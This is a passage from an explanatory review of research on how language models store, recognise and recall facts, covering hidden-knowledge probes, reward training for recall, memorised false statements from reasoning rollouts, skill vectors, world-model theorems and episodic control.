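Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. They measured how well a model knows an answer by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and scoring both:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs.

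The Volvo question had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If the score is the probability that Gemma writes the answer, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. K rose to 5/8 when the researchers showed Gemma each answer and asked whether it was true. They also used other questions to train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

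On average, the probe's K was 40 per cent higher than the best K from the models' outputs. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies a good deal between models.

The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9 per cent of the questions, the reference answer never appeared among the samples, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when they added it. Some of these cases may be luck. A probe that ranked answers at random would put the right answer above four wrong ones a fifth of the time, and less often if there were more wrong answers, as there presumably were for most questions.

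Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the reference answer had always been among the candidates, so part of the problem is that, for some questions, the model never generates the right answer in its 1,000 samples.

### Recognising and producing

People often recognise a name that they can't recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave the model the text leading up to a fact, such as an article on Oasis that stops just before the name of the club where the band played its first gig. They counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied the missing name, or answered a question about it after reading the same text. They then asked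 four questions without the text, two about which club it was and two in the reverse direction, about which band played its first gig there. They counted the model as knowing the fact if it got all four right more than half the time.

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. The definitions exaggerate this gap, because a model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. Comparisons between kinds of fact are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from popular pages and 94.5 per cent of those from obscure pages. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones and 63.3 per cent of the obscure ones.

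Most models also did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of the direct questions and 74 per cent of the reverse ones. But the reverse questions were no harder when the answers were multiple-choice. A model that fails to recall a fact in reverse may therefore have stored more than a one-way habit but have trouble producing the answer.

Recognition is easier partly because the model only has to choose among a few options, while an open question allows almost any answer. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models on invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to judge whether an answer was right before they could produce it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged production more than recognition. After further training on a different cure, the models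 named the new cure but accepted both as correct. Recognising an answer is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than producing it.

### Rewarding correct answers

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested whether reward can help models recall facts they have stored. They told three models with 7 or 8 billion weights to answer factual questions as briefly as possible, without writing out any reasoning or looking anything up. Each model wrote five answers to a question, and another language model checked them against the correct answer. The researchers used GRPO to train each model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

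The researchers removed test questions that asked for a fact in the training set. To find them, they searched for training questions similar to each test question and had a language model decide whether any asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining questions was as follows (in per cent):

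| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 49.4 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 4.2 |
| Supervised, on correct answers | 51.8 | 23.7 | 22.1 | 4.0 |
| DPO | 52.4 | 22.9 | 17.8 | 4.2 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 53.7 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| Reward | 59.9 | 34.1 | 22.3 | 3.9 |

On Natural Questions, reward training also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent, and that of a Qwen model with 72 billion weights from 34.6 to 49.6 per cent. PPO worked about as well as GRPO. Supervised training quickly improved accuracy on the training questions but hardly improved it on the test questions, so those models had mostly memorised the answers they saw.

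Reward training had a much smaller advantage over supervised training on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things. The gap was 0.2 points for Qwen and less than 2 for the other two models. On SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions, reward training slightly lowered Qwen's and Llama's scores and raised OLMo's by less than a point.

Yang and colleagues attribute the SimpleQA result to a lack of reward, since the models almost never answered correctly. But models trained on easier collections, where rewards were plentiful, also improved little on SimpleQA, so a lack of reward can't be the whole explanation. The simplest explanation is that models of this size haven't stored most of those facts, so better recall can't produce them.

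The researchers also looked at which test questions the models learned to answer. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each question. They then counted how many questions each model got right after training, among those it had previously got wrong when always choosing the most probable next token. On Natural Questions, the trained models got right 6 to 13 per cent of the questions whose correct answer had never appeared in the samples, about 52 per cent of those whose answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84 per cent of those whose answer had appeared at least 65 times.

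With one or two tries per question, the trained models often did as well as the untrained ones with 16 or 32. With 256 tries, the gap was much smaller. Most of the improvement therefore came from answers the untrained models could already produce occasionally.

### Which training questions helped

To find out which questions the models learned from, Yang and colleagues sorted the training questions in the same way and trained separate models on equal-sized subsets. Training only on questions with no correct answer in 128 samples produced 83 per cent of the gain from the full training set. Training only on questions with 3 to 64 correct samples produced 70 per cent of that gain, and training only on those with at least 65 produced 31 per cent.

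It is easy to read the first figure as meaning that the hardest questions supply 83 per cent of the total gain and all the others supply 17. But the three figures add up to 184 per cent, so they can't be shares of one total. Each compares two separate training runs:

(accuracy after the subset − accuracy before) / (accuracy after all questions − accuracy before).

Suppose training on all the questions adds 12 points. Training on only the hardest questions would then add about 10 points, and training on only the middle group about 8.4. Models trained on both groups together gained, on average, as much as models trained on all the questions, which in this example is 12 points rather than the 18.4 you would get by adding the two separate gains.

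The overlap suggests that the model learns much the same thing from different questions. If it had learned only the answer to each question, none of the subsets would have helped on the test.

A model can learn from a question it failed 128 times because it may still have a small chance of answering correctly. If that chance is 0.5 per cent on each try, there is a 53 per cent chance that all 128 samples will be wrong. During training, the model samples five answers to each question in each of eight passes, so it has an 18 per cent chance of finding the correct one at least once, even if it doesn't improve in the meantime. GRPO then gives that rare success a large advantage, whereas a question the model always gets right contributes nothing.

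Meanwhile, practice on other questions also makes this answer more likely. In the runs that used only the hardest questions, the average reward started close to zero and rose steadily.

### Reasoning towards a fact

These models had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning can help a model recall even a single fact, though it isn't obvious why, since there are no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, so both versions had the same weights. Reasoning helped even when the models had up to 100 tries at each question, and in one case it nearly doubled the share of questions they could answer.

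Part of the benefit came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent with this filler. A single "Let me think." helped less. Accuracy fell again with very long filler, and no length of filler matched real reasoning.

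The content of the reasoning accounts for much of the rest of the improvement. Without reasoning, Gemini named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave it the facts it had listed, leaving out the statement that named the tenth king. It still got the answer right. When they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. They compare this to priming in people, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

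This method is risky because the model has to supply the related facts itself. When all the facts in its reasoning were correct, 41.4 per cent of its final answers were right, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one fact was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. A smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

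Results from the Wikipedia facts also suggest that reasoning helps with recall. In models trained to reason, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts a model had stored but not recalled directly, and only 5 to 20 per cent of those it had apparently not stored. The difference would probably be smaller if reasoning only improved guesses, although a model that hasn't stored a fact may also know less that would help it guess.

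None of this shows that reward can improve reasoning of this kind. Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested whether it can in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, by training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. The model could reason before answering, and its reward depended almost entirely on the final answer. Accuracy, counting only answers that exactly matched a reference answer, rose from 36.5 to 63.6 per cent.

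But many of the earlier answers had been correct, just not in the expected form. Under looser scoring, where another language model extracted the answer and the extracted text only had to contain a reference answer, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent. So well over half of the 27-point gain came from learning to give answers in the expected form. This is unsurprising, because the reward for an exact match was twice the reward for a longer answer that contained it.

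Some of the smaller gain still seems to come from better recall. On Natural Questions, which the model hadn't trained on, accuracy by the looser measure rose from 30.7 to 34.9 per cent. On SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent, which could be chance. Supervised training on the model's own successful reasoning helped less, reaching 63.8 per cent on TriviaQA.

The reasoning didn't look much better. Its average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and when only the trained model got a question right, the answer often came up earlier in its reasoning. Ma and Hewitt say the model sometimes seemed just to guess better after thinking briefly.

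### Looking up medical codes

The value of reasoning is easier to see when facts belong to a hierarchy. In one system of medical codes, 57.95 means replacing a urinary catheter, and all codes beginning with 57 are for operations on the bladder. A model that can't recall the exact code may still remember what the first two digits mean.

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Hierarchical Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and Mireshghallah, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1, which DeepSeek built from V3's base model, on multiple-choice questions about medical codes. The paper uses three prompts. One asked only for the letter of the answer, one also asked for an explanation, and a structured prompt told the model to recall the hierarchy and then rule out options one by one. The table gives accuracy in per cent, based on the majority answer from three runs.

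| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.1 | 77.8 | 23.7 |
| Answer with explanation | 63.2 | 79.0 | 15.8 |
| Structured | 71.7 | 79.2 | 7.5 |

The structured prompt contained no medical facts, so V3 must already have had the knowledge it used to close two thirds of the gap. With Qwen3-235B, the ordinary model given the structured prompt even outscored the reasoning model, by 63.1 to 58.0 per cent.

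Some of this is inference rather than recall of the codes themselves. In the catheter question, the other options were about the eye, a joint and the heart, so a model that knew only that 57 stands for the bladder could work out the answer without having stored code 57.95. These scores therefore don't show how many codes a model can recall.

Zhang and colleagues also had the two DeepSeek models trace patent categories up to their nearest shared parent. On questions that required at least five steps, both models chose the right answer 67.7 per cent of the time, but R1 described the route more accurately, scoring 0.60 to V3's 0.50.

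The researchers also compared the internal activity of related Qwen models before and after reasoning training. Their activity was more similar when the models read a statement of a code's meaning (0.85 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction) than when they read a question about it (0.65 to 0.73 in the middle layers). The researchers conclude that training changed how the models retrieve facts more than how they represent them.

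That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is a weak test of it. A statement already includes the answer, so a model reading it has less to retrieve. The comparisons also use finished models, and R1 had supervised training as well as reward training, so the gap between R1 and V3 doesn't isolate the effect of reward.

### Better recall or better guessing

The experiment by Yang and colleagues isolates reward training, but its gains might come from something other than better recall, such as learning to phrase answers in a way that the judge accepts. To check the judge, people marked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, so the models hadn't learned to get wrong answers accepted.

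The judge rejected some correct answers, but fewer after training. The number of answers marked correct rose from 45 to 59 by the judge's marking and from 56 to 64 by the human marking, so 6 of the judge's 14-point gain in this sample came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The sample is too small to show how much of the whole gain has this cause, but the published figures probably overstate the improvement in recall.

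Wording is unlikely to explain all of the gain. Supervised training on thousands of answers in the expected form raised Qwen's accuracy on Natural Questions by only 2.3 points. A reward for matching the reference answer exactly, which should also teach the expected form, raised it by 3.7 points, and the judge's reward raised it by 12.7. However, the exact-match reward is given less often, so comparing it with the judge's reward isn't entirely fair.

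Training must often have changed which answer the models favoured. If they had only learned to settle on the answer they already favoured, taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model should have worked nearly as well as training, but it helped only slightly.

Better guessing is harder to rule out. A model might learn that questions of a certain kind usually have famous people as answers, which would help with new questions too. But supervised training should teach the same pattern, and it helped much less on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Learning such patterns may explain why supervised training did so well on PopQA. Training on one collection also improved accuracy on others with different topics and styles, except for SimpleQA. This makes it less likely that the models had only learned what one collection's answers tend to be.

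The results for questions that the model had sometimes answered correctly before don't show whether its recall or its guessing improved, because a good guesser would also choose answers it already found plausible. There may also be no sharp line between an educated guess and a faint memory. A better test would sort facts by whether the model had stored them, as in the Wikipedia experiment, and then train it on other questions. If recall improved, the gains should be mainly on the stored facts. Asking the same questions in reverse would also show whether the improvement is limited to one direction.

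So far, better recall seems the most likely explanation for much of the gain. The test facts appeared nowhere in the reward training, so reward can't have supplied them or strengthened them one at a time. It must have changed something more general about how the model retrieves stored answers. Retrieval is a skill, and would be called procedural in people, even though the tests measure knowledge of facts. This explanation also fits the limits on how much information a reward can carry, because one change in how a model searches its memory can improve thousands of answers.

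This inference applies only to facts the model didn't train on. On a training question, reward strengthens a particular answer, and it would strengthen a false one just as readily if the judge accepted it.

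## New facts and false facts stored by reward training

A false statement can earn a reward even when the judge accepts only correct answers, because the judge usually checks only a reasoning model's final answer, not the reasoning before it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model that writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona and 3,000 metres tall, retracts both statements, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so the training step makes the false statements more probable along with the correct answer.

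If models remember such statements, reward training stores something that looks like a fact but is false, in addition to building skills and improving recall.

### Memorised mistakes

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on two sets of questions. TriviaQA covers general knowledge that was probably in the models' pretraining data. QuALITY asks multiple-choice questions about particular stories and articles, so the researchers first trained the models on those texts, then had them answer without seeing the texts. Each model went through about 3,600 questions once and wrote eight answers to each.

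The researchers then looked for false statements in the reasoning behind correct answers. They used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the reasoning with the original story or with web pages. One researcher checked 200 of the TriviaQA statements that the model had marked as false and agreed on 98 per cent of them. Between 27 and 55 per cent of the sentences in correct rollouts contained a false statement.

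To measure memory, they turned each false statement into one option of a multiple-choice question, next to three alternatives that GPT-4.1-mini had made up. They put the question to copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The memorisation score is

m = (average of a over the later copies) − (a for the last copy before the statement appeared),

where a is 1 if a copy chooses the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model first writes that Everest is in Arizona between the second and third saved copies. If the second copy doesn't choose Arizona, but five of the six later copies do, the score is 5/6 − 0 = 0.83.

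The table gives average scores over the six models, in percentage points.

| Where the false statement came from | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| A rollout with a correct final answer | +5.7 | +4.0 |
| A rollout with a wrong final answer | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| A question left out of the training | +0.5 | −0.1 |

The difference between the first two rows is good evidence that the reward caused the increase. If models simply came to favour whatever they had written, the false statements that led to wrong answers should have shown an increase too.

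The increase is small, though, and "memorise" may be too strong a word for most of it. Before the training step, the models already chose the false statement 61 to 80 per cent of the time on QuALITY and 35 to 48 per cent on TriviaQA, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Reward training mostly strengthened mistakes the models already tended to make.

Training also sometimes replaced a correct answer with the false one. In 39 of 200 sampled TriviaQA questions, the made-up alternatives happened to include the true answer. Over the course of training, the number of these 39 questions on which the model chose the true answer fell from 27 to 15, while the number on which it chose the false statement rose from 8 to 14. The models also became less likely to reject a false statement that had earned a reward. When the researchers replaced one alternative with "None of the above", the models chose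 that option less often after the false statement had been rewarded, by 7.2 percentage points on average. They chose it more often when the statement had come from a rollout with a wrong answer.

Memorisation was strongest on the hardest questions. One likely reason is that GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, which also strengthens any mistakes in the same rollout. Another possible reason is that a model has stored less information about the subject of a hard question, so less of it conflicts with the false statement.

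Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to its score. On TriviaQA, the score averaged 3.9 points for false statements that the model let stand and 3.8 for those it retracted. The retraction labels were right about nine times in ten, so labelling errors could hide a small difference but not a large one. A person who reads "Everest is in Arizona; no, that's wrong" learns nothing false from it, but a training step makes the model more likely to write both halves, and the first half may later appear without the second.

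The models also retained the false statements. The better evidence is that recall generally held for the rest of the first pass through the training questions, when no question was repeated. After a second pass, recall was generally as high as just after each statement had appeared, or higher. This is weak evidence of durable memory, because the models may have repeated the same mistakes and been rewarded for them again.

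Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the average QuALITY score only from 5.7 to 5.1. The penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, so a stronger one might lower the score further. PPO gave about the same scores as GRPO.

A more direct remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. The method in *KnowRL* (2025) splits the reasoning into single statements, compares each with a knowledge base, and adds the share of supported statements to the reward. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that a penalty for every false statement might discourage a model from proposing a wrong idea and then correcting it, which is good reasoning.

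### How a model learns from its own text

Reward training can store text that the model wrote itself. A model picks each token partly at random, so it might produce a particular sentence only once in 50 attempts. Rewarding that sentence can make the model produce it nearly every time.

This is consistent with the limit of one bit per right-or-wrong reward, which applies to how much the model can learn about the checker's rule, not to how much text a training step can make more probable. Suppose a model that knows nothing about a woman gives one of 1,024 possible dates as her birthday, and then answers a different question about her correctly. If training fixes that date in the weights, the model has stored ten bits of specific content after a reward worth at most one bit. But the ten bits came from random sampling, so they carry no information about her real birthday.

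In the Ghent vocabulary lesson, students saw the translations on a screen, and the reward prediction error influenced how well they remembered them. In reward training, the model generates the content itself, and the reward influences whether the model keeps it. The model could store a true fact in its weights this way if it happened to write the fact and the judge accepted the answer. It would then have learned something about the world, as the child did when the teacher nodded at "Paris".

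Reward training can't store text that the model never writes. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a small Gemini model that completes Python code. The model memorised 17.6 per cent of a set of examples when it trained on them directly, but 0.9 per cent when only its reward model had trained on them. The researchers counted an example as memorised if the model continued its opening almost word for word and a control model that hadn't trained on it did not. The control excluded easy completions, such as a closing bracket.

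They also invented 100 file paths that looked like private information, such as a folder belonging to "MeganCollins", and trained the reward model to give high scores to code that included them. A model trained directly on the same code reproduced the paths half the time, but the reward-trained model never did. Presumably it never wrote one of the paths during training, so it never received the high score for one.

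The language model still learned a crude general preference from the reward model, but almost none of the specific content behind it. Many of the examples the reward model had learned to score highly were comments, which begin with "#" in Python. When Pappu and colleagues weakened the drift penalty, the language model ended up writing nothing but "#".

Training on human preferences without a reward model, as in DPO, avoids this bottleneck because the examples are in the training text. Two Gemma models trained with a related method memorised 18.2 and 19.5 per cent of the examples.

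Chance matters for text that a model writes only occasionally. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured this with small language models trained from scratch on puzzle games. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only the hammer beside it works, so a good player switches to the hammer after the key has failed twice. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed this switch.

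When it appeared in one in 23 such decisions, the model learned to switch in 21 of 30 reward-training runs. When it appeared in one in 232 or less often, the model did not learn to switch in any of 90 runs. In those 90 runs, reward training cut the hammer's small initial probability by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards in the other games.

The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. With about 35 such groups expected, a run had an even chance of learning. More training could therefore make up for infrequent switching. When switching occurred at only one decision in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch with four or eight times as much training.

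The puzzles had nine such rules, and most runs learned to switch tools on all nine or on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during reward training, but its probability of switching tools on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned to try the other tool when the usual one fails, and only two tools lay beside each obstacle, so a success on any rule helped with all the others. Arbitrary facts such as birth dates share no such strategy, so these results don't show that 35 successes would be enough to teach 35 facts.

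### Are the stored answers facts or verbal habits?

The parrot that says "Paris" to get a nut has a verbal habit, and "Everest is in Arizona" might be one too. The models did learn their false statements in a single pass through the questions, although they were already inclined to make many of them. They also kept choosing the false statements when the format changed from free reasoning to multiple choice, and shuffling the options or replacing the made-up alternatives hardly changed the scores. But this is only a weak test, because choosing an answer from a list is easier than producing it.

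Two harder tests of whether a model has stored a fact are asking it to recall the fact in reverse and asking it to reason from the fact. If a model had learned that Everest is in Arizona, an experimenter could ask it which famous mountain stands in Arizona, or which currency a climber would need at the foot of Everest. No study appears to have run either test on answers learned from reward, but results from supervised training offer a rough comparison.

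Models trained on facts in one direction often fail to recall them in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse. A model trained only on the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob", for example, may be unable to name Bob's wife. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found that a model with a billion weights almost never answered reverse questions correctly after one-way training, but did so half the time after they changed the training data. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that the answer to the reverse question has to follow from the original fact. If the fact is that Alice admires Bob, a fair test can ask who admires Bob, but not whom Bob admires.

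Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models could answer in reverse only if training had also made them predict the name that normally comes first. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. The same requirement would probably make reverse recall hard after reward training. A policy gradient adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the model writes, not of those in the question. If the question mentions Everest and the model writes "Arizona", the model gets no practice at getting from Arizona to Everest. But a model that reasons at length may write the names in both orders, which could help.

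A failure on this test would therefore be weak evidence about reward in particular. If failing suggests that reward-trained answers are verbal habits, it suggests the same about many facts learned through supervised training.

Checking whether a model can use a fact as a premise may be the better test, because models given supervised training sometimes pass it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes several examples. In one, researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. In another, researchers trained models to pick the riskier of two options, and some of the models could then report that they were risky, although the training data had not stated this. These trained tendencies were easier to report than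 a typical human skill, such as the mirror drawing that H.M. learned but could say nothing about.

The direct experiment would be to train two copies of a model on invented facts that it can sometimes guess, one copy by reward and the other on sentences stating the facts. Once both copies answered the original questions equally well, the experimenter could test them on the reverse questions and on questions that use the facts as premises. If the reward-trained copy did worse, the teaching signal would be the likely reason.

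### Adding facts by supervised training

A developer who wants a model to learn a new fact will usually put it in the training text instead of waiting for the model to guess it. But Atmakuru and Goyal cite a 2024 paper by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can encourage hallucinations. A model can also train on a passage without becoming much better at answering questions about it.

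Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, tried to supply the facts by supervised training and the ability to use them by reward. They first fine-tuned a model, Qwen2.5-7B, on one set of documents and then trained it by reward to answer questions about them from memory. Subtracting the weights before the reward stage from the weights after it gave what they call a skill vector. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on new documents and added the vector:

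final weights = weights after fine-tuning on the new documents + skill vector.

The new copy had no reward training on its own documents, and the vector came from other documents, so the vector should contain few if any of the new facts.

The original model scored 32.7 per cent on questions about passages from SQuAD, a reading test, without seeing the passages. Fine-tuning on the passages alone raised this only to 33.5 per cent. Adding synthetic text that spelled out the passages' implications raised it to 39.7 per cent, and adding the skill vector as well raised it to 56.9 per cent. On much longer documents, the vector raised accuracy from 30.1 to 38.1 per cent.

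Tang and colleagues also compared the vector with reward training on the new documents. On ten long documents, fine-tuning alone scored 32.9 per cent, adding the vector raised this to 44.6, and 100 steps of reward training on the same documents gave 46.2. A vector trained on different material therefore provided most of the gain from reward training. This is good evidence that the reward had mainly taught the model how to retrieve and use what it had read, though some of the gain may have come from something simpler, such as learning to give answers in the expected form.

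They also found that the weight changes from supervised training and from reward were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. This alone would prove little, because two random directions among millions of weights would also be nearly orthogonal. But two separate supervised updates were clearly correlated, which makes the comparison more informative. The experiments used only one family of 7-billion-weight models, though, and nearly orthogonal updates need not correspond neatly to "skills" and "facts".

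The skill vector's advantage shrank from 17.2 points with one passage to 5.8 when the model had to absorb 2,067 at once. At that size, supervised training on synthetic text written by GPT-4.1 did just as well without a reward-trained vector. Better training text can apparently replace some of what the model learns from reward.

The order of training also mattered. When the researchers did the reward training first and then fine-tuned the same model on the new documents, it scored 30.3 per cent, slightly lower than with fine-tuning alone. Learning the new facts seems to have disrupted the model's ability to use them.

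### Knowledge in a policy

A learner can also have knowledge it never puts into words. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. It had the rules and the results of its own games, but no human games to learn from. Ryle described the opposite case, a chess player who can recite every maxim and still plays stupidly.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that simple regression models could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the internal activity of the trained AlphaZero network. Many of these concepts became predictable around the time that AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing quickly. A successful prediction shows that the information is present in the activity, but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

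*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) went further and looked for concepts that human games lacked. The researchers kept only concepts they could teach to another AI agent, then made chess puzzles from them for four of the world's top grandmasters to study. Because another player can learn and apply these concepts, they are more than fixed responses to familiar positions.

However, AlphaZero learned from more than the results of its games. It used the rules to search through possible moves, and it saw the new position that each move produced. The truths of chess follow from the rules, so AlphaZero could discover a great deal that nobody had told it, but arbitrary facts can't be discovered this way.

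Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a more general result about agents that are given a goal and choose actions to achieve it. If such an agent succeeds often enough on sufficiently varied goals, anyone who can observe its choices can work out approximately how its environment behaves. This holds however the agent learned, even without an explicit model of the world.

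A goal in the theorem can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, the probability P̂ worked out from the agent's choices satisfies

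|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof obtains P̂ by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, an experimenter might let a robot succeed either by having a sticky door open on at most 30 of 100 pushes or by having it open on more than 30. The robot's first move shows which outcome it is pursuing. The experimenter can estimate how often the door opens by changing the number 30 and noting where the robot's choice switches.

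If P is 0.5 and the agent is as good as possible (δ = 0), goals of 51 steps determine P to within 0.1, and goals of 5,001 steps to within 0.01. If P is 0.01, goals of 51 steps leave an error of up to 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore do well without having learned about rare events.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities, and a route from every state to every other, which rules out irreversible damage. It also assumes the agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the last two assumptions and requires less generality of the agent.

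The theorem depends on long goals, since Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent perfect only at goals for the very next step need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, not how likely each result is. The theorem is therefore compatible with a value table that leaves out whether a lever brings food or water, because a rat that only ever wants one thing from one lever doesn't have to handle varied goals.

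"Contains" has a weak meaning here. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would contain a world model by this definition, even if nothing in it looked like a description of the world. The agent may be unable to state the probabilities or use them for anything except choosing actions. The theorem also doesn't show that the model comes from reward. An agent that trains on many goals sees what follows each of its actions, and those observations may supply most of the model.

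The only facts the theorem covers are those an agent needs to achieve its goals. If some of those goals depend on knowing the capital of France, the agent can succeed at them only if its policy reflects that fact, wherever it learned it. An agent whose goals don't depend on the fact can meet every condition of the theorem without knowing it.

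## Episodic memory and agents that learn to use a store

A learner often comes across a fact long before the fact is useful. If a woman mentions in March that her sister can't eat nuts, this may not matter until a dinner in June, and no reward in March could have marked it as worth learning. A learner that keeps records of separate events doesn't have to know in advance what will matter, because it can go back to the records later.

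### What a store of events needs

An event happens only once, so an episodic store has to record it after a single exposure. It also has to keep records separate, or the memory of Tuesday's lunch will blend into the memory of Wednesday's. It needs a way to find the right record from a cue, such as a face or a question.

Values and policies don't keep events apart. Suppose one restaurant has served someone a meal worth 10 and a meal worth 0, and another has served two meals worth 5. The average is 5 for both, and it doesn't reveal that the first restaurant can be superb, let alone which dish was so good. Single events also fade from a running average. If the learning rate is α, the share of the stored value that comes from one outcome, after n more outcomes, is

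α(1 − α)ⁿ.

With α at 0.1, the latest meal has a weight of 10 per cent in the value estimate, which falls to about 1.2 per cent after 20 more meals. A higher α would give the latest meal more weight but make the weight of earlier meals shrink faster. A policy has much the same problem, because each training step changes parameters that earlier steps have also changed.

### Episodic control

Lengyel and Dayan (2007), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, proposed that brains have a third way of choosing actions, besides cached values and planning with a model. When a reward is larger than expected, the learner stores the whole sequence of situations and actions that led to it. If it later encounters one of those situations, it repeats the stored actions. If several sequences fit, it follows the one that earned the most reward.

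Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, gave computer programs a version of this that uses a table. At the end of each episode, such as one game, the program works backwards through its steps and updates the entry for each one:

Q(s, a) ← the larger of Q(s, a) and R.

Here R is the return, the total (possibly discounted) reward that followed action a in state s. If the table has no entry yet, the program writes R. In an unfamiliar state, it finds the k most similar states in which it has tried the action, and averages their entries:

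Q(s, a) = [Q(s₁, a) + … + Q(s_k, a)] / k.

It nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose a maze has three junctions in a row, A, B and C, with two ways on from each. Only one of the eight routes leads to food, which gives a reward of 10. A rat finds the food on its first run and keeps taking the same route. The table compares the values that a TD learner and an episodic controller would store for the correct choice at each junction. The TD learner has a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting, and updates A first.

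| Successful runs | TD value at A | TD value at B | TD value at C | Episodic entry at all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 | 10 |

After one success, the TD learner has learned which way to go only at C. It still chooses at random at A and B, so it has a one in four chance of finding the food on its next run, while the episodic controller goes straight there. A TD learner that kept a trace of its recent steps would do just as well in this maze. In a large neural network, though, one success would barely change its behaviour, because the learning rate has to be small to prevent big changes for one experience from damaging what the network has learned from others.

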